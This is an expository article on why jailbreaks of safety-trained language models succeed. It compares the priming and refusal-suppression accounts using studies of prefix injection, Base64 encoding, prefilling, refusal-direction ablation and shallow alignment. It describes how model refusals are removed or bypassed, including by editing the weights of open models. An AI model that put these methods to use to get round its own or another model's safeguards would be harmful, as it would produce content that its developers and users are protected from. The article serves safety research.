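# How jailbreaks work: priming the answer or suppressing refusal

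## Two explanations of why a jailbreak works

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to break into a house, but answer when the user surrounds the same question with extra text. Developers have blocked many jailbreaks since the first public chatbots appeared, but people keep finding new ones.

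Researchers disagree about whether jailbreaks work mainly by priming, which gives the model the start of a harmful answer that it continues as it would any text, or by suppression, which weakens the internal signal that produces refusals. A developer who accepts the priming explanation would train models to stop a harmful answer they have already started, while one who accepts the suppression explanation would try to protect the refusal signal.

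### How a chat model answers and refuses

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The model $M$ assigns token $y_t$ the probability $P_M(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it.

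This loop treats inserted tokens the same way as tokens the model produced. That makes prefilling possible, in which someone fixes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue from there. In the notation of *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026), if the reply begins at position $p$ and an attacker fixes its first $k$ tokens, the model chooses its first token at position $p+k$, with all $k$ fixed tokens already in its context.

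A chat template turns the loop into a conversation by using fixed tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. A base model, trained only to predict text, has no particular tendency to answer questions or decline them. Further training produces the instruct model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful ones. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and instruct versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. The base version produced harmful answers 68.6% of the time, and the instruct version never did. The figures for Google's Gemma-7B were 85.4% and 2.1%.

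Refusal training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies, some of them refusals of harmful requests. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on work by Bianchi and colleagues, a training set with only about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Reinforcement learning typically follows. The model writes its own replies, and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

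The behavior that safety training rewards has changed over time. OpenAI trained its o3 model to choose between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward for GPT-5 that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a safe partial answer can score higher than a flat refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three models and found that the method, and not only the data, changed how the model computes refusal. A mechanism found in one model may therefore not apply to the next. Qi and colleagues reported one regularity, called shallow alignment, in which safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

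### What researchers can read and change inside a model

These models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. They cannot copy from later positions, so words forced into the reply cannot change what the model computed while reading the request.

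The residual stream is a sum of vectors, so researchers often look for a direction in it that represents a property of the text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations (the vectors inside the model) for each set, and subtracted one average from the other. From the resulting candidates, they selected a refusal direction, which makes a model stop refusing when removed and makes it refuse when added. A harm direction tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful. The two directions need not be the same, since a model could in principle represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

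The experiments in this field combine a handful of tools:

- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations.
- Steering adds a chosen vector $v$ to the activations while the model runs: $x \leftarrow x + v$.
- Ablation deletes a component or a direction to see what depends on it. For a direction $\hat{r}$ of length one, the operation is $x \leftarrow x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$, which removes the part of $x$ that lies along $\hat{r}$ and leaves the rest alone.
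- Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, for instance from a run that ends in refusal into one that ends in compliance, to see which of them cause the behavior.
- Attention knockout blocks attention from chosen positions to chosen earlier positions.

A probe reads a model's internal state without changing it. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues note in *MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for such studies, that evidence without an intervention is correlational. A probe can find harm represented in a place that has no influence on what the model does next.

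### Where the two accounts come from

Both accounts derive from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed that jailbreaks exploit competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes those goals conflict.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea with two simple attacks. In prefix injection, the user asks the model to begin its reply with a harmless-looking, agreeable phrase. The researchers reasoned that the model obeys because training penalised it for refusing harmless instructions, and that it then keeps going because refusals rarely follow such a phrase in the text it learned from. In refusal suppression, the user sets rules for the reply that exclude the usual wording of a refusal. This makes the words that open a refusal less likely, so the model starts some other way and continues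 from there.

GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of 32 harmful prompts under prefix injection, compared with 6% when a neutral greeting replaced the agreeable phrase and 3% with no attack. Under refusal suppression, it gave on-topic answers to 25%, which fell to 0% when Wei and colleagues inverted the rules. So the specific wording mattered, although these gaps are five to eight prompts, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 resisted prefix injection entirely.

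The priming account grew out of prefix injection and the suppression account out of refusal suppression, but Wei and colleagues did not treat the two as rivals. They described both attacks as ending in continuation. They also had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, and acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. Later work on open models has kept the idea of a contest. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition between the model's drive to continue and the defenses it acquired in safety training. If there is a contest, an attacker can win it by strengthening the drive to continue or by weakening the defenses, and the two accounts disagree only about which of these a jailbreak does.

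A third possibility is that the model never recognises the request as harmful, so the jailbreak has no refusal to overcome. Wei and colleagues called this mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Their main example was Base64, an encoding that rewrites text as strings of ordinary characters. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful prompts in Base64, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it could not understand the input.

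Plain English can have the same effect. Yuan and colleagues show that o3 answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material but refused a blunter request for the same information. In the reasoning it wrote before responding, o3 treated the neutral version as a calculation to carry out and the blunt one as a weapons request.

The evidence from translation is more mixed. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) measures attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under an attack, as judged by another language model. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct answered none of 200 harmful prompts in English but 13.7% of the versions translated into other languages. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. Olmo might have recognised the harm in translation as well as it did in English and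 still failed to refuse, so a rise like this doesn't by itself show that the model missed the harm.

### Why the outputs cannot decide

A toy calculation, with invented numbers, shows how general that difficulty is. Let $c$ be the pull to continue, $r$ the pull to refuse, and $c - r$ the log-odds that the model complies, so that

$$P(\text{comply}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c-r)}}.$$

With $c = 1$ and $r = 4$, the log-odds are $-3$ and the model complies about 5% of the time. A priming attack that raises $c$ by 5 brings the log-odds to $6 - 4 = 2$ and compliance to about 88%. A suppression attack that lowers $r$ by 5 has the same result, since $1 - (-1) = 2$, and so does an attack that does half of each. Disguising the harm would also bring compliance to 88% if the pull to refuse depends on the model detecting harm and falls by 5 when it doesn't. Counting harmful replies can't distinguish these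 cases, even with a very large sample.

Pushing the model toward refusal doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. If a researcher adds 5 to $r$ during the attack, the primed model goes to $6 - 9 = -3$ and the suppressed model to $1 - 4 = -3$, so both drop back to 5%. Setting $r$ to 4, its value without an attack, does distinguish them. The suppressed model returns to 5%, while the primed model stays at 88% because its $r$ was already 4. Similarly, setting $c$ back to 1 stops the attack on the primed model but not on the suppressed model.

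Real models do not come with $c$ and $r$ labelled, and the choice of what to measure can favor one explanation in advance. Yang and colleagues describe prefilling as erosion of refusal, although it looks like the clearest case of priming because the attacker writes the start of the answer. They tracked a harm signal and a refusal signal token by token through forced openings. Both signals weakened, but by the end of the forced words the refusal signal had fallen to the level of harmless requests, while the harm signal stayed above that level.

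However, the refusal signal comes from the model's output weights for words such as "sorry" and "cannot", so a low reading may partly mean that an apology has become unlikely to come next. If the priming account is right, an apology would be unlikely halfway through a compliant sentence.

### Five tests

Interventions can distinguish the two explanations better than outputs can, if the explanations imply different results for them. In the table, "seeded text" means the start of an answer that an attack places in the reply or gets the model to write.

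| Test | Priming account | Suppression account | Unrecognised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the effect appear in a base model? | Yes; continuing text needs no safety training | No; a base model has little refusal to weaken | No; the attack evades something that only safety training adds |
| Does the model still represent the harm? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does restoring the refusal signal to its normal level stop the attack? | No; the signal was never low | Yes | Yes |
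| Does cutting off the seeded text stop the attack? | Yes | Not once the signal has dropped | No; the attack needs no seeded text |
| At which point of the reply does the outcome become fixed? | In the opening words | Wherever the refusal signal drops, possibly before the reply begins | Before the reply begins, as the model reads the request |

Each of these is easy to run badly. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), a study of prefilling in small open models, applied versions of all five and documented several ways they can go wrong.

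A base model answers many harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so its raw attack success rate is not very informative. Kwon made the same internal cut in the base and instruct versions of a model and compared how much it reduced harmful content in each. If the effect appears in the base model, ordinary continuation is enough to produce it, though safety training could still add to the effect in the instruct model.

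The harm test can distinguish unrecognised harm from the other two explanations, but it can't distinguish those two from each other. It also reveals almost nothing about prefilling if the probe is applied to the request, because the forced words come later and the score is the same with or without the attack. The test is more useful for attacks that reword or encode the request, but a low score on those may reflect unfamiliar phrasing. Kwon's probe averaged 0.97 on harmful prompts in the style of its training data but only 0.49 on harmful prompts from another source.

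Taking the harm reading from the reply instead brings a different problem, because the reading followed whatever words were there. At the reply's first position, it fell from 2.80 without an attack to 0.22 when the reply was forced to open with agreement. It fell further, to −0.82, with a harmless opening that agreed to nothing.

The restoration test has to use "normal level" in the same sense as the toy calculation. Yang and colleagues sensibly measure their reference in the template just before the forced words begin, but the target they restore to can exceed the refusal signal they found there. Raising the signal above its normal level would stop the model even if the jailbreak worked by priming. A researcher also needs to know that the restored signal caused the refusal. When Kwon overwrote the whole residual stream at the start of the reply with an average taken from harmful requests,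 refusal returned in every case. An average taken from harmless requests had the same effect, so the overwriting had merely disrupted the continuation. For gentler interventions that add a vector, the usual control is a random vector of the same length.

To cut off the seeded text, researchers need to use attention knockout and compare the result with removing the same amount of attention from other positions. Blocking attention from later positions doesn't affect the first free token, because the model computes that token at the position of the last forced one. A harder problem is that if the seeded text must keep acting to suppress refusal, cutting it off would bring refusal back under the suppression explanation too. Making the same cut in a base model helps, because a harmful continuation that collapses there cannot have depended on suppressed refusal.

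To find the point at which the outcome becomes fixed, researchers intervene on one stretch of the reply at a time and see where the intervention still changes the result. The strength of the intervention at each position has to be the same for every stretch. Kwon had to redo an early version because the condition covering every position included the forced words and the half-reply conditions left them out, so the effect of position couldn't be separated from the effect of including the attack text. The suppression account is compatible with different timings, since a refusal signal can drop while the model reads the prompt or, as in Yang and colleagues' measurements, gradually over the forced words. Evidence about timing can more easily contradict the priming account, because if the outcome is already settled at the last token of the template, before the reply begins, the model had no answer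 to continue.

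## Removing the refusal direction

The strongest evidence for the suppression account comes from an experiment that used no jailbreak prompt. Arditi and colleagues deleted a single direction from the activations of 13 chat models, which then answered plainly worded harmful requests they had been refusing. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

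### Finding and deleting the direction

The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at the template tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply, where the model has read everything and written nothing. Let $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ be the activation at token position $i$ and layer $l$ on instruction $t$. Each position and layer then gives one candidate direction, the harmful average minus the harmless average:

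$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

The subtraction cancels what the two sets share, such as being English instructions inside a chat template. A model with 32 layers and five such template tokens yields 160 candidate directions. The researchers tested them on held-out instructions and kept the one whose removal made the usual opening words of a refusal least likely. Adding the chosen direction also had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged.

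They also excluded the last fifth of the layers. Close to the output, a direction may represent little more than the word "I", the first word of refusals such as "I cannot help with that". Deleting that direction would stop the model from writing this kind of refusal without revealing much about how it decides to refuse.

This procedure selects a direction by its effect on refusal, so researchers can use it without knowing what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent something like harm or danger, and later work found a separate harm direction.

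To delete the direction, the researchers scaled it to length one and applied the ablation formula from the previous section at every layer and every token position. They added the unscaled vector at every position too, but only at the layer it came from. This difference makes sense because later layers can write a deleted direction back into the residual stream, whereas an added vector stays there.

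The researchers scored replies to the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench, a public test set. The refusal score is the share of replies that contain a stock refusal phrase, and the safety score is the share that Meta's classifier Llama Guard 2 judges safe. On Llama-3 8B, deleting the direction lowered the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15, so about one reply in seven contained no stock refusal phrase but was still judged safe. The other models showed the same pattern, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions.

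Deleting the refusal direction left the models' other abilities mostly intact, so general damage is unlikely to explain why they stopped refusing. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed, though scores dropped on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

Editing a model's weights makes the same deletion permanent, so anyone who can download the model can remove most of its refusals without further training. But the edited Llama-2 7B could apparently still refuse when an instruction told it to. Llama 2's default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, tells the model to avoid harmful content. With that prompt, the edited model answered 22.6% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench test set, compared with 79.9% without it.

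### Compliance without a seeded answer

These models complied even though nobody gave them the start of an answer or asked them to begin agreeably. In the toy calculation from the previous section, deleting the refusal direction sets the pull to refuse, $r$, to 0 and leaves the pull to continue, $c$, at 1. The log-odds of compliance are then 1, so the model complies about 73% of the time. An instruct model answers requests unless something stops it, so removing that obstacle is enough. This rules out any version of the priming account in which a harmful answer requires seeded text.

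Removing the refusal direction doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks work by suppression, because disabling refusal one way is poor evidence about why it fails in other cases. Deletion also intervenes directly inside the model, whereas a prompt can change the activations only through what the model computes from the text. A prompt might succeed by some other means while the refusal direction stays at full strength. Arditi and colleagues checked this for a single adversarial suffix on a single model and found that the suffix did weaken the direction.

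The results of this experiment are compatible with the priming account. The researchers chose the direction by its effect on the first word of the reply and then deleted it everywhere. Perhaps deletion matters mainly because the model no longer opens with an apology and then continues from whatever opening it writes instead. That would fit the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues reported. Deleting the direction at every position can't test this explanation. Researchers would have to delete it only while the model reads the request, or only at certain points in the reply.

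The suppression account predicts little effect in a base model, which raises the question of whether the signal comes from safety training. Arditi and colleagues found that directions taken from chat models already separated harmful from harmless instructions in the corresponding base models. They concluded that safety training repurposes an existing representation.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a different measurement, which suggests that the instruct model inherits less of its refusal direction from the base model. It used OLMo-3 7B, a model from the research institute Ai2, which publishes checkpoints from throughout training. Reblitz-Richardson computed a direction from the same contrast in the base and instruct models and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The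 similarity was 0.155, about twice the upper end of a matched chance comparison (0.070). It stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 late checkpoints of pretraining.

Both findings can be true, because a direction can separate two sets of prompts without being the main difference between them. But if most of the refusal signal is new in the instruct model, as the OLMo-3 result suggests, then a jailbreak could suppress something specific to safety training.

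### Other models and other kinds of refusal

Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the deletion on newer models. On held-out harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5 7B. In Llama-3.1 8B it fell only from 90% to 47.5%.

The Llama result is weaker evidence against a single direction than it looks, because Reblitz-Richardson edited one layer per model, while Arditi and colleagues deleted the direction at every layer. The method of removal also matters. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the OLMo-3 direction from the activations at one layer, instead of editing that layer's weights, the model changed its decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests, but it switched from complying to refusing on 33 of them and from refusing to complying on only 17. Doing the same with five random directions of the same length changed no decisions.

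Deleting the refusal direction also lowered Llama-3.1's accuracy on a set of moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while deleting random directions left it at about 75%. The direction therefore represents more than refusal in this model.

GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, is the clearest exception. Among the directions whose removal left its output coherent, the best turned 4% of refusals into compliance. Removing another direction, averaged over the reasoning that the model writes before it replies, eliminated 88% of refusals, but only by turning the output into nonsense.

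All these tests concern harmful requests, but models also refuse for other reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets contained hate speech or requests for help with crimes. Others contained questions with missing information, requests for things a text model can't do, or questions that treated the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

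Adding almost any of the 11 directions made refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise together until the model refused nearly everything. The wording of the refusals varied by direction. The direction from questions that treated the model as a person produced refusals stressing that it isn't human, and the one from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. The refusal rates were similar partly because, at these strengths, they were near the maximum and had little room to differ. In Qwen-7B, however, adding the incomplete-question direction left the refusal rate at about 50%, where it started.

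The directions' effects differed more when the directions were deleted. Joad and colleagues tested each deletion on prompts that the model had refused. Deleting the direction from a general safety set, which is the closest to Arditi and colleagues' own, flipped 12.5% of refusals in Qwen-7B, 14.1% in Llama-3 8B and 1.8% in Gemma 2 9B. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets flipped 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%, respectively.

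Despite the paper's title, that mixed direction is a single direction, and it removed most refusals of every kind. The narrow directions probably did worse because an average over one type of prompt includes the topic as well as the refusal, and mixing the types averages the topics out. The low figures for the narrow directions are also somewhat hard to interpret, because Joad and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that deleting the safety direction makes refusals collapse on the safety-style sets. That is hard to reconcile with 1.8% on the pool.

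| Model | Study | Refusals tested | Share removed by deleting one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Arditi and colleagues | Harmful requests | 99% |
| OLMo-3 7B | Reblitz-Richardson | Harmful requests | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reblitz-Richardson | Harmful requests | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Reblitz-Richardson | Harmful requests | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reblitz-Richardson | Harmful requests | 4% |
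| Qwen-7B | Joad and colleagues | 11 kinds, mixed direction | 87% |
| Llama-3 8B | Joad and colleagues | 11 kinds, mixed direction | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Joad and colleagues | 11 kinds, mixed direction | 81% |

### A cone of directions

Even where deleting one direction is enough, others may work too. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for others using gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until deleting it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The resulting directions worked about as well as the mean-difference ones and did less damage. In Gemma 2 9B, deleting the mean-difference direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while deleting the one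 found by gradient descent lowered it to 56.7.

They then searched for whole regions of such directions. Given perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, the region is a cone containing every combination with no negative coefficients:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by drawing 256 vectors from it and deleting them one at a time. The weakest vectors became less effective at removing refusal as the cone gained dimensions, though the decline was smaller in larger Qwen models than in small ones.

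A single mechanism can produce a cone of refusal directions. Suppose a model refuses whenever two coordinates of its activation add up to more than 3, and a harmful request sets both to 2. The sum is 4, so the model refuses. Deleting the first coordinate lowers the sum to 2, and the model stops refusing. Deleting the second coordinate, or any direction between the two, also stops the refusal. These directions form a two-dimensional cone with perpendicular edges, even though the model makes a single decision by adding two numbers.

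Perpendicular directions need not be independent. When Wollschläger and colleagues deleted a direction perpendicular to the mean-difference one, the mean-difference direction also became weaker in later layers, because those layers use the output of earlier layers. The researchers therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, under which deleting either direction must leave the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Their search still found several directions that met it. Each new one worked less well than the last, but all worked better than random vectors.

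In Gemma 2 2B, deleting four or more of these independent directions together produced more harmful answers than deleting the mean-difference direction. Deleting several mean-difference directions from different layers produced no such increase, which suggests the independent directions capture different parts of refusal.

It is less clear how different the parts are, because the researchers trained every direction toward the same target replies, which they had generated using the mean-difference direction. They list this as a limitation. Independent parts can also contribute to the same decision. In the invented example, deleting one coordinate leaves the other at 2, so the two are separate inputs, but both feed into a single decision.

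### Sparse features and backups

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) broke refusal into smaller pieces using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they collected the features closest to the refusal direction and discarded those that had little effect on the probability of the reply beginning with "I".

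Across all prompts, this left 110 features in Llama-3.1 8B and 2,538 in Gemma 2 2B. Deleting them produced harmful answers to 70% of prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Deleting equal numbers of randomly chosen active features instead produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma.

Many of the critical features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the prompts where they were thought to matter. When Prakash and colleagues deleted only the active ones, successes fell from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama and from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma. They concluded that refusal has backup features that switch on only after others are deleted.

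The dormant features may have less to do with refusal than with how the autoencoder handles an altered activation. About 97% of the dormant Llama features that became active on template tokens did so on the marker that opens the text, and many of the dormant features' automatic descriptions mention punctuation or programming syntax. But at least some of these features seem to affect refusal, because when the researchers forced them to high values in Gemma, the model called meditation illegal and declined to discuss it. The exact feature counts shouldn't be given much weight either, since Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

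They also looked for additional features that interact with the critical ones. In Llama, deleting only these additional features worked on 330 of the 372 prompts. This probably worked largely through the original features rather than a separate mechanism, because the deletion also switched off 12% of the active original features and weakened the rest by 81%. In Gemma, deleting the additional features worked on only eight prompts.

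### A distributed signal and the suppression account

Reblitz-Richardson traced which attention heads in OLMo-3 write the refusal decision into the residual stream. The most important head accounted for 11.7% of the measured effect, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Deleting a single direction still removed every refusal, because all those heads wrote to much the same direction.

Jailbreaks could work by suppressing refusal even if the refusal signal has more than one dimension, so the cone alone isn't evidence against the suppression account. Joad and colleagues' mixed direction even suggests a large shared component that a single attack could target.

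The cone makes the suppression account harder to test. A researcher who tracks only the mean-difference direction during a jailbreak might see its level hold steady and conclude that the attack suppressed nothing, even though the level of a different refusal direction had collapsed. Restoring one direction to its normal level could also fail to bring refusal back even if the jailbreak did work by suppression. The cone therefore makes a failed restoration weaker evidence against suppression, though a successful one is still informative.

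Backup features pose a more direct problem for the idea that jailbreaks suppress refusal. If new features switch on when others fail, an attack that weakens only part of the refusal signal should often be stopped by the rest. A successful prompt would then have to weaken most of the signal at once, act early enough that the backups never start, or work by some means other than suppression. The evidence for backups is uncertain, so it favors the last possibility at most slightly.

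GPT-OSS-20B is the hardest case for the suppression account, because no one has identified a signal in it whose removal cleanly stops refusal. The search method may be the reason. Reblitz-Richardson tried only a few directions, all from averaged activations, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that in many models, especially the Qwen2.5 family, most mean-difference candidates were unusable because their side effects were too large. A gradient search on GPT-OSS-20B might find a direction that averaging missed. Until someone finds one, researchers have no refusal signal to track in that model during a jailbreak, so they can't test the suppression account there.

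## Forcing the first words of the answer

Prefilling supplies the first words of a model's reply without changing its weights, whereas deleting the refusal direction makes a model comply without giving it any words to continue. Prefilling is the clearest case for the priming account, and it worked to some degree on every model in the largest study of it so far.

### What prefilling changes

Normally a model that receives a request $x$ draws its first token from $P_M(\cdot \mid x)$. Under prefilling, an attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens of the reply, $\hat{y}_{1:k}$. In the notation of *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), the first token that the model chooses for itself is then

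$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}).$$

The request $x$ is the same in both cases. Someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) assembles the whole token sequence, so they can put any text in the model's turn. A company that serves a model over the internet can refuse to accept text for the model's turn.

The forced words come after the request, so they don't change the model's internal representation of the request. Kwon found that Qwen2.5-1.5B normally refused 100% of harmful requests, but only 3% when its reply had to open with a short agreeable phrase. About 94% of the replies that didn't refuse contained coherent harmful content. Refusals fell slightly less in some larger models, from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium.

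The model complied with requests that it recognises as harmful and refuses without the attack, so a failure to recognise harm can't explain these results. Its recognition of harm also seems to keep some influence on whether it refuses. When Kwon weakened the forced opening until the model refused 41 requests and complied with 29, the probe's harm score predicted moderately well which requests the model refused (an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer, where 0.5 is chance). The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that recognising harm pushes the model towards refusal and a strong enough opening outweighs it.

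### Shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues explain the weakness by splitting the probability of a harmful answer $h$ at its first token:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. Suppose one model produces that token with probability 0.001 and then completes the answer with probability 0.9, while for another model these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.045. Both give the harmful answer with probability 0.0009, so they look the same in ordinary testing. But if an attacker forces the first token, the probability rises to 90% in the first model and 4.5% in the second.

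To find out which kind of model current training produces, the researchers paired their 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ran the base and instruct versions of Llama and Gemma models over these answers, and at each position $k$ computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions' predictions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

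This measure is zero when the instruct model and its base model give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities differ more. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Several words into a harmful answer, the instruct model was predicting the next word much as its base model would.

The divergence curve alone may overstate the case. Text gets easier to predict as it goes on, and two models that are both nearly certain of the next token will agree on it whatever their safety training. The behavioral result is more convincing. Llama-2-7B's instruct version gave harmful answers to 42.1% of the instructions after five forced tokens, 51.5% after ten, 56.1% after twenty and 57.0% after forty. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens, and the rate levelled off below the 68.6% that the base model reaches with no forced words.

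Qi and colleagues also tested the reverse by giving base models the opening words of a refusal. Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the opening, and Gemma-7B's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The longest opening, an apology followed by a statement of inability, had the largest effect in both models. These models had no safety training, so ordinary continuation must be enough to complete a refusal once it has started.

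Instruct models begin their refusals in very similar ways. Llama-2-7B's instruct version began its replies to 96.1% of the harmful instructions with one of two stock phrases. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that every refusal the same model gave to 50 harmful requests began with the word "I". Although "I" could just as easily begin an offer of help, forcing replies to start with a typical first token of a refusal substantially reduced harmful output under a range of jailbreaks.

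A model can also skip its usual refusal opening by chance. Qi et al. cite an attack that adds no text and samples many replies at different randomness settings. Under this attack, Llama-2-7B's instruct version gave harmful answers to 54.9% of the 330 instructions. Qi et al. attribute this to samples that occasionally start with something other than a refusal, which the model then continues.

### Why training changes mostly the opening

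Part of the reason is that, as Qi and colleagues point out, people who write example replies for training don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning rarely supplies such examples either, because it scores only replies that the model itself writes. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the scoring system to penalise.

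Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that the learning process would favor the opening anyway. They start from the assumption that, beyond some position $t_c$, a base model is almost certain how a reply continues:

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c.$$

In supervised fine-tuning, the push on a correct token's score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. The push is 0.99 for the first word of a refusal if the base model gives it a probability of 0.01, but only 0.01 for a word in the middle that already has a probability of 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption and some bounds on the size of the updates, the model's predictions at later positions stay close to the base model's throughout training. The proof covers supervised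 fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

Their measurements fit the assumption only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but settled at around 0.5, which would leave about half of the maximum push. Some of that push only teaches the model to prefer one wording of a refusal over another, so the argument may still be right about why the opening changes most, but it doesn't show that later positions should hardly change.

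*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers the related explanation that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive training signal from many positions at once.

The training method affects how shallow the result is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. For standard DPO, the average reduction over positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 across three models, which makes a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely. A version that trains in stages raised the figure to 9.0. That is hard to reconcile with later positions staying close to the base model, though training can make one particular unsafe text less likely without making the model stop and refuse.

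### How often it works

*Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of opening on 485 harmful requests. One agreed and restated the request, and the other added a few words that began the answer itself. On the chat version of Llama-2-7B, the first succeeded 35% of the time and the second 91%, according to human rating, compared with 0.4% for no attack. On Vicuna-7B, a more weakly protected model, either opening succeeded about 85% of the time, as scored by Llama Guard. One author did the human rating and counted a reply as harmful even if the model backtracked after giving harmful content.

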